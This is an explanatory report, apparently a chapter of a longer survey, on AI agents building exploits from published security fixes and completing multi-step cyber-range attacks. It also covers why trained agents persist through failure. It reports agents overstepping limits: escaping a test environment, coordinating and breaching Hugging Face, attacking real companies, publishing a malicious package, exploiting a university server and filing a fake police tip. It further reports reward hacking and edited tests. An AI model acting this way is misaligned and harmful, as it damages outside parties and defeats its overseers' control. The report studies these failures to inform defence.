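A published fix points to the flaw, as in the example of the invented server, so an attacker no longer has to search the rest of the program. The attacker still has to work out which message reaches the faulty line and how to use the error to take control of the program.

Comparing the old and new versions is harder with commercial software, because the maker publishes only compiled code. An attacker has to compare processor instructions without the names and comments a programmer would rely on. This used to take specialists weeks. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used.

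*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this time models can save. The researchers took 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and gave each agent the changed code, the severity rating and the engine from before and after the fix. They removed the developers' test for the flaw, which might have shown how to trigger it. An exploit counted only if it ran native code to read a secret outside the engine's reach and failed on the fixed version.

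Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It built its first exploit in just under an hour and had built eight after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. The times are for the fastest of three trials per flaw, so an attacker with only one trial might wait longer or fail. As in the earlier Firefox test, the agents attacked only the engine and did not have to escape the browser's sandbox.

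Firefox is open source, so its fixes appear in the public code before Mozilla releases the new version. The median wait for these flaws was 19 days. An attacker watching the code could therefore have had an exploit for the engine more than two weeks before most users could install the fix.

The researchers also tested 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Microsoft had fixed them in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The agents received only what an attacker could have obtained on the day of the fix, though standard tools had already converted some of it into a more readable form. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours. It was also the only model to build complete exploits, which gave an ordinary user full control. It built them for eight of the 18 flaws, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

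Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to exploits. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and fully exploited one from the "unlikely" group. Microsoft based its ratings on what it could expect human researchers to do. So a company that uses such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may now be taking more risk than it realises.

In a third demonstration, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. One of the more complex exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In a few cases the model referred to exploits that others had already published, so this result is weaker evidence of independent skill than the one on Windows.

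### Failures, missing defenders and the value of protections

Mythos Preview could not exploit every flaw it found. One was in a virtual machine monitor, the program that lets a cloud provider run several customers' systems on one physical computer while keeping them apart. A customer could use the flaw to write outside the permitted memory on the host computer, which would easily crash the host, but the model could not use it to take control. The model also found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them because of the kernel's layers of protection.

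These failures date from April 2026, and later systems have done better at some similar tasks. In November OpenAI reported controlled tests in which agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined flaws to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the host. Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave GPT-6 Astra security objectives against current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found substantial gains at the easy, medium and hard levels, but the model solved none of the objectives at the highest level, "elite".

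A successful exploit is only one part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers still have to find suitable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Most tests leave these parts out. When two OpenAI models took over a whole simulated company network at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, no team was monitoring the network or responding, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. The institute says a real attacker would also need to gain initial access and outpace any defenders, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

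Active defenders could make some of these exploits much less useful. An agent in a benchmark can crash its target a hundred times and restore it each time. On a company's live server, the first few crashes might alert an administrator, who could disconnect the machine before the exploit worked. But this protection is weaker if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the same software, as anyone can with Linux or Firefox, and wait to use the exploit until it is reliable.

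Many protections deter attackers mainly by making an exploit tedious to build. Carlini and colleagues expect agents to weaken these much more than others, because an agent can work through tedious steps quickly and cheaply. The researchers have more confidence in measures that block a whole method of attack, such as address randomisation and W^X. Even these can fail when an attacker has a second flaw. In ExploitGym, a few agents got past address randomisation in the Linux kernel by finding information that revealed the addresses or by using parts of memory that made the exact address unnecessary. Such a protection still forces the attacker to find and combine more flaws, and each addition is another chance for the exploit to fail.

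## Why agents keep working until a task is finished

In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 ended its attempts much sooner than the older Opus 4.6, so newer models are not always more persistent. An agent's persistence depends on what its developers rewarded in training and on the scaffold that runs it.

### How training rewards a finished task

After a model has learned from large collections of text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a check scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the check is often a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

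Suppose a model makes ten attempts to repair a bug. In two attempts, its first repair works, which scores 1. In five, the first repair fails and the model stops and describes what it tried, which scores 0. In the other three, the first repair fails, but the model reads the error message, tries a different repair and passes the tests, which scores 1. Training reinforces the choices in all five successful attempts. In three of them, those choices include continuing after a failure, so the model can learn to persist without being told to.

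The incentive to keep trying holds even when success is unlikely. If only a finished task earns a point, stopping earns nothing, while another try with probability *p* of success earns *p* points on average. Developers can change this by deducting points for each extra try. If the deduction is 0.02 points, the model scores better on average by stopping once its chance of success falls below 2%. Developers can also reward the model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Without measures like these, training does little to teach the model when to give up.

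An agent may keep working even when it cannot finish its task. According to OpenAI, a training run in May 2026 gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete, with links to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access and could not open the files, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task effectively impossible. The agent still spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to get the outside access it had been denied. A person would probably have reported that the files would not open after a few minutes of trying.

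Companies publish little about how they score effort or honest failure. Incentives explain why persistence is common among trained agents, but not why Opus 4.7 gave up sooner than Opus 4.6.

### What the scaffold adds

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and it carries nothing from one call to the next except what the scaffold includes in its input. A run that lasts many hours therefore depends on the scaffold keeping records.

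An agent might spend six hours trying to prove the flaw in the invented server. Each time a test message fails, the scaffold returns the error and lets the model try again. When the record of the run grows too long, the scaffold has the model summarise it and continues from the summary. The agent can also save notes in a file, for example that the server rejects any length above 4,096, so that it doesn't test larger values again once the original error message has dropped out of its input. It may hand part of the work to helper agents. One helper might read the code that handles incoming messages and return a paragraph about it, which leaves more room in the main agent's input. If the model declares the task finished without a working proof, the scaffold can prompt it to continue.

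These devices can also mislead the agent. It may spend another hour on failed tests if a summary leaves out the 4,096 limit, or not try the only route that works because a summary wrongly lists a piece of code as unreachable.

Long runs use many tokens, partly because the scaffold keeps sending the model its earlier work. In SEC-bench Pro, the benchmark of flaws in very large programs, Lee and colleagues recorded an average of 494 responses, 655 tool calls and 36 million tokens for each V8 flaw that Opus 4.6 attempted. That is about 73,000 tokens per response, most of them presumably earlier text that the model was rereading.

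### Coherence, disposition and restarts

An agent may work for a long time because it can keep track of a long task, because it is disposed to try again, or because a program keeps restarting it. These causes look the same to an observer, but any one of them can be present without the others.

Coherence is the ability to remember what has been tried, recover from mistakes and plan what remains. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that many older models lacked it and stopped making progress early in a run because they lost track of their situation, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. Giving them a larger budget mostly increased the cost of the run, with little further progress.

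Disposition is whether the model tries again after a failure or writes its final report. Opus 4.7 was probably coherent enough to continue on many of the ExploitGym tasks it abandoned.

When a program keeps starting new agents, any one of them can give up without ending the search, as in Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD. But a new agent learns nothing from earlier failures unless the scaffold passes on notes.

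A long run also doesn't prove that the agent is making progress. Lee and colleagues allowed 90 minutes per flaw. Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on only 14. In the runs it completed, Opus 4.6 solved between 58% and 91% of the flaws, depending on the program, and did better than GPT-5.5 on all three programs. This comparison favors Opus 4.6, since the flaws it finished in time were probably the easier ones. Its search was also less focused. Checking its candidate inputs for Firefox's JavaScript engine took 7,914 executions, compared with 1,899 for GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 solved more of those flaws (46 to 29).

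### The arithmetic of a long attack

To take over a company's network, an attacker usually has to complete many steps in order, such as finding a weak machine, gaining control of it, collecting passwords and using them to reach the next machine. If there are *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *q*, the whole chain succeeds with probability:

*q*<sup>*n*</sup>

If a task has 20 steps and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, its chance of finishing the whole task is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%.

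Now let the agent try each step up to three times. It fails a step only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Each step then succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the chain succeeds with probability 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or 98%. For *m* tries per step, the formula is:

(1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Chance of success per try | One try per step | Three tries | Ten tries |
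|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 7% | 98% |

*Probability of completing all 20 steps.*

Persistence can make up for a lack of skill. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts but tries each step up to ten times completes a chain of steps about as often as one that succeeds on 90% of its attempts and tries each step up to three times.

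The benefit of retrying depends on the agent being able to resume where it failed. If each step of a 20-step chain has a 90% chance of success, three fresh attempts at the whole chain give only a 32% chance that at least one succeeds. With no limit on attempts, an agent that repeats only the failed step needs an average of 22 tries at individual steps to finish, while one that starts over after every failure needs 72. At a 50% chance per step, the averages are 40 and about 2.1 million. A program that only restarts the model is therefore a poor substitute for a model that can keep track of its progress through a long task.

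All these figures assume that failed tries are independent and carry no penalty. A model with a blind spot gains little from further tries, just as it does when searching for flaws. But the formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because an agent that learns from a failure is more likely to succeed next time.

On a real network, failed tries may also lock accounts or alert defenders. If each failed try carried a 5% risk that a defender would notice and end the attack, the agent with a 90% chance per try and three tries per step would succeed 88% of the time instead of 98%. The agent with a 50% chance and ten tries would drop from 98% to 37%, because it has far more failed tries.

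### AISI's simulated company networks

AISI tests how well agents carry out such chains in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. Experts build each range for AISI from machines, services and vulnerabilities. In the earlier ranges, these formed a sequence of steps that began after the attacker gained initial access to the network.

One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a small company's network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

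Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the equipment and software that run a physical process. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but Mythos Preview could not finish it in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its failure doesn't show that it would have trouble with industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model finished in 3 of 10 runs. Models finished a 32-step range before this one, which shows that steps differ greatly in difficulty, a factor the simple formula ignores.

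| Results published | Model | Range | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
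| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With ten runs each, the rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. But even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

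Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers planted no route to the goal. The company's office, management and research parts each have their own system of Windows accounts, so an attacker who controls one part does not automatically control the others.

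The agents started with a connection to the network but no password, and their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

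Both models kept working until they succeeded, but the newer one usually finished sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Mathur reports that one further run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, so the table shows 11 runs for that model and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

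A wrongly configured router made the test easier than AISI had planned, because the agents could reach internal systems from the start instead of first having to break into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against use in cyberattacks and turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because of a technical conflict. The simulated company had no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on.

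The lack of human defenders matters most when testing persistence. Automatic protection software ran on the machines, but an agent could fail many times over 15 hours without anyone shutting it out. Zero Energy therefore comes close to the formula's assumption that failed tries have no penalty, which doesn't hold at a company with an alert security team. The result is strong evidence that these models can stay coherent through a long attack, but weaker evidence that they could finish one against active defenders.

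Irregular found a similar improvement with CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan a complete attack, adapt it and recover from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

### How long a task agents can complete

Ranges take months to build, so AISI also tracks progress with a collection of shorter security tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it, regardless of how long the model takes. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it would succeed at four out of five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

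In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means growth by a factor of almost six a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though AISI could not tell from two models whether the trend had changed. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general, using results from METR, a non-profit research group.

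The test's tasks are now too short to measure how long the best models' horizons are. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it also solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the token limit. The human times are uncertain as well, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

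If an agent had an 80% chance of succeeding at each task and only one try at each, it would complete an attack of ten such tasks in a row only 11% of the time. To succeed more often, it would need to notice when a task failed and try again.

### How success grows with the token budget

An agent has to stop when it reaches its token limit, so AISI has measured the effect of raising that limit. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the estimated time horizon of the best models rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The extra tokens give the same model more room to explore, test its work and correct mistakes. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to succeed at about 8% of AISI's security tasks, and none completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

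An agent needs roughly thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, judging by AISI's security tasks and METR's programming tasks. A fixed token limit is therefore most likely to stop agents on the longest tasks. An agent that fails may only have run out of tokens, though more tokens might not have helped in every case.

Newer models generally gain more from a large token budget than older ones, which fits the idea that extra time helps only an agent that stays coherent. The estimated pace of progress therefore depends on the budget. Over the past year, the trend in the time horizon was about 60% steeper when AISI allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

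More tokens help most when the agent can check its own work. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. An agent has no reliable way to check medical advice, so it may keep revising a wrong answer for hours.

An agent's operator can use a budget for one long attempt or split it among several short ones. A long attempt suits a task whose later steps depend on earlier discoveries, such as taking over a network. Separate attempts are useful in a search where one lucky idea is enough and a fresh start may avoid a mistaken assumption. Many systems combine the two by running several long attempts in parallel.

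The cost of large token budgets is no longer a serious obstacle for attackers. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a range test with 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model may not be able to finish the attack, but someone could run it 70 times for the cost of one attempt with Opus.

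### Why developers want persistent agents

The same trait is useful in ordinary programming. Suppose an agent adds the missing comparison to the invented server. The server now rejects the message that used to reveal memory, but three of its 200 tests fail because the comparison is too strict. It also rejects empty words, which some users' programs send to keep a connection open. If the agent stops there, it has replaced a security flaw with a fault that the maintainer has to repair. A persistent agent reads the failed tests, corrects the comparison and runs everything again.

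Repair is also a chain of steps. The agent must reproduce the flaw, find its cause, write a fix, rebuild the program, check that the proof of vulnerability no longer works, run the tests and look for the same mistake elsewhere. If every try had a 90% chance of success, an agent with one try at each of these seven steps would finish 48% of repairs, and an agent with three tries at each would finish 99%. Failed tries do little harm because the agent works on a private copy that it can break and restore. In this respect, persistence helps a defender more reliably than an attacker, whose failures may raise an alarm.

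Some programming work would be impractical without persistence. Epoch AI's MirrorCode test requires agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on this test and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident calls persistence "valuable" but warns that it can amplify misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended). The agent that corrects its comparison after three failed tests and the one that kept looking for unreachable spreadsheet files both responded to failure by trying something else. To keep the useful behaviour without the harmful kind, developers have to teach an agent which further attempts are allowed, and rewarding it for finishing the task does not teach it this.

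## When an agent breaks into other systems to finish its task

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. They were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of exploit-building skill, and their search for a way to pass led to the attack.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI runs such tests to measure the most a model can do, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, reduced the models' tendency to refuse, and let some agents reason for far longer than it allows for customers. One of the two models tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration with other agents.

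OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. On 8 July, agents got out of the test environment by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI ran there. They also began leaving each other messages, and agents with different tasks shared tools and passwords.

On 10 July one agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts that were publicly readable on the internet. The next day, agents used credentials and flaws that Hugging Face did not know about to run their own commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

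Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about the company's own systems on 19 July, and staff connected the two events a day later. By then, agents had also gained administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### What Hugging Face found

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dating from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds.

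OpenAI says the agents also tried various attacks that failed; these failures set them back little. According to Willison's summary of Hugging Face's account, a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, and the main difference was speed. The agents could test more routes than a person and replace a failed one sooner.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

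The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names suggest a connection to ExploitGym or a related benchmark. An ordinary thief would probably have used the same access to look for something to sell.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in contact with each other joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face, by contrast, inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions.

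OpenAI's account helps explain why solutions would not have been enough. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the secret that ExploitGym requires. But the published benchmark also checks whether an agent used the assigned flaw, and some agents had read about this check and warned the others. The agents reasoned that a secret obtained by cheating would not count. In many cases, they were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so none of this work improved their scores.

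### OpenAI's evidence on causes

Reward hacking means earning the score for a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found that workarounds had earned reward. One task told an agent to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time. It earned the reward because the post showed the right time. Another agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original into its answer and also scored well. This kind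 of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The tasks themselves were another factor. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in any of OpenAI's attempts before the incident. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very difficult rather than impossible, but the agents had trouble telling the difference and rarely gave up on either kind.

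OpenAI also compared agents with different reasoning allowances and found that those that used more reasoning effort were more likely to find the message board and take part.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and scaffold from one of OpenAI's products could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI identifies that product as Codex, its programming agent, in its technical report, but as ChatGPT in its summary.

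### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The experiment with product instructions is the closest of these findings to a controlled comparison, because OpenAI kept the benchmark the same while changing the agent's instructions and scaffold. It suggests that a model's set-up strongly affects whether it goes out of bounds. But the instructions and scaffold changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Many attacks can also remain after a large drop in the rate. If half of all runs had attacked outside systems before the change, a rate 100 times lower would still mean 50 attacks in 10,000 runs.

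The effects of impossible tasks and of persistence are much harder to separate. An agent that can't solve its task keeps working until its budget runs out, so the agents with unsolved tasks probably had the longest runs. Suppose an agent has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of trying something out of bounds at each decision. On an easy task that takes 50 decisions, it has a 5% chance of going out of bounds at least once. Over 500 decisions the chance is 39%, and over 5,000 it is 99%.

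Participation would then rise with both difficulty and effort, even if the agents were no more reckless at the end of a run than at the start. OpenAI says its agents did turn to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on, but the participation figures alone can't confirm this. OpenAI could test it by comparing agents on solvable and unsolvable tasks after the same number of decisions.

Contact between agents helps explain how the behavior spread, but not how it started, because the first agent to leave a message had nobody to answer it. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover attacks on Hugging Face, then continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents read similar messages and refused to take part, and one of them wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

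Weak containment doesn't explain why the agents tried to reach Hugging Face, but it made this possible and gave the problem time to grow. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym run, and they decided to let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

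To measure the effect of rewarded workarounds, OpenAI would need a second model with the same training except for those rewards. Anthropic has run an experiment of this kind, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could cheat, then tested it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model tried to break out and attacked simulated outside companies. The same model before this training did not go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

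This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to such attacks, even when nobody has asked it to attack outsiders. It is weaker evidence about July, because all 80 environments allowed cheating, whereas a spring 2026 review of Anthropic's normal mix flagged just over 10% of environments for problems of any kind. The concern is older. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic researchers warning that models that learn to reward hack may "develop reward-related goals and pursue them in other situations".

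### Experiments with impossible tasks

When an agent cheats on a hard task, it is often unclear whether it could have succeeded honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this doubt by altering the tests in standard programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function rejects 7. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating.

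The researchers told the models to leave the tests alone. The strictest instructions also told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Some models edited the tests anyway, and others added an exception to their code for a single case, such as the number 7. Even under strict instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in large software projects when one expected value was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other.

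The study then changed parts of the set-up one at a time, using the contradictory tests:

| Change | Model | Type of task | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | GPT-5 | Single file | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | GPT-5 | Large project | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | Claude Opus 4.1 | Large project | 55% | 50% |
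| The model can end the run and call for a person | GPT-5 | Large project | 54% | 9% |
| The model can end the run and call for a person | o3 | Large project | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback replace one | Average of all models | Large project | 33% | 38% |

Strict instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on small tasks but reduced it much less on large ones, where giving the model an option to end the run worked far better. This may be because the scaffold normally returned failed submissions with feedback for another attempt, so a model that had correctly objected to the test still had to submit something. With the new option, an objection ended the run immediately. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less, so it helps only if the model is inclined to use it.

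In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, extra attempts raised cheating by only five percentage points. But the experiment allowed at most ten submissions, far fewer attempts than the agents in July had, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect over days of work.

### Claude's attacks during security exercises

The models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated on code they were working on, which harmed nobody else. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four later incidents in which Claude models, working alone, went beyond their task and attacked real systems during security exercises. They were supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The outside company that built the exercises had left the internet connection open by mistake, although the instructions said there was none.

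In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. No agent in these incidents exchanged messages with another agent or had to break out of anything, so an agent can attack outsiders without doing either.

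Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how often they would do the same to a real company.

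### Anthropic's October 2026 report on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported milder cases from its internal tests and its staff's use of Claude, this time on real websites. It called most of them "persistence", meaning that a Claude model that cannot complete its task "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

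Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when it got an error. The model found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used it to run its own commands there and finished the calculation. Mythos 5 twice reached public data that agencies normally charge for, once during a test and once while working for an Anthropic researcher. An unreleased model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then filled in and submitted the real form.

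The case that attracted the most attention fits the definition less well. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip from an invented witness who remembered seeing someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Persistence seems a poor explanation because no obstacle had blocked the model. Unclear limits and access to a live website are enough to explain the tip.

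In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before finally submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. This looks more like an error of judgement than a workaround. Training a model to give up sooner probably wouldn't have prevented either case.

The police had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

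Anthropic considers the real-world effects of all these cases minimal, and they were far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But they happened during ordinary work such as calculations and web forms, so agents can overstep their limits without being told to attack anything. In a more serious case, OpenAI apologised in September after one of its agents hacked an Australian government health data portal, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

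### Why no malice is needed

When only a finished task earns reward, an agent that can't finish by permitted methods gains nothing by stopping or by repeating them. A forbidden method with even a small chance of working earns more reward on average, so training favours it. The agent doesn't need to dislike the owner of the system it attacks, or to have any goal beyond the task. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym.

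Agents can recognize a problem with their actions even when they act without malice. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and one of OpenAI's agents described its attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before noting that the goal was a solution. Anthropic calls this disposition recklessness, meaning that a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm.

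A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why it acts. Anthropic first said its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, then decided it had trusted their written reasoning too much. Researchers edited the original record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran Mythos 5 from points in that record. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

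The attacker's motive makes little practical difference to the victim, since Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines regardless. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the early internet, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion.

### Training agents to stop, report failure or ask

Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and developers also award 0.1 points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. A forbidden method with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 points on average, so an honest report earns more. But the developers have to know which tasks are impossible. If they reward every report of failure, an agent with an 8% chance of solving a hard task honestly also earns more by giving up. Agents would then lose some of the persistence that makes them useful.

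OpenAI said in August that it was expanding training of this kind. It rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it assesses how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. The company is also training agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

Anthropic's newer models offer some evidence of progress. The fall from about 80% to 30% in the exercise without a permitted solution is large, but 30% is still far from safe, and the cause of the fall can't be determined from the comparison. More evidence is available about a related fault, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. This has generally become less common across Anthropic's released models, and the company suspects that changes in training caused the decline. In an experiment, adding more training on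 good conduct reduced the tendency.

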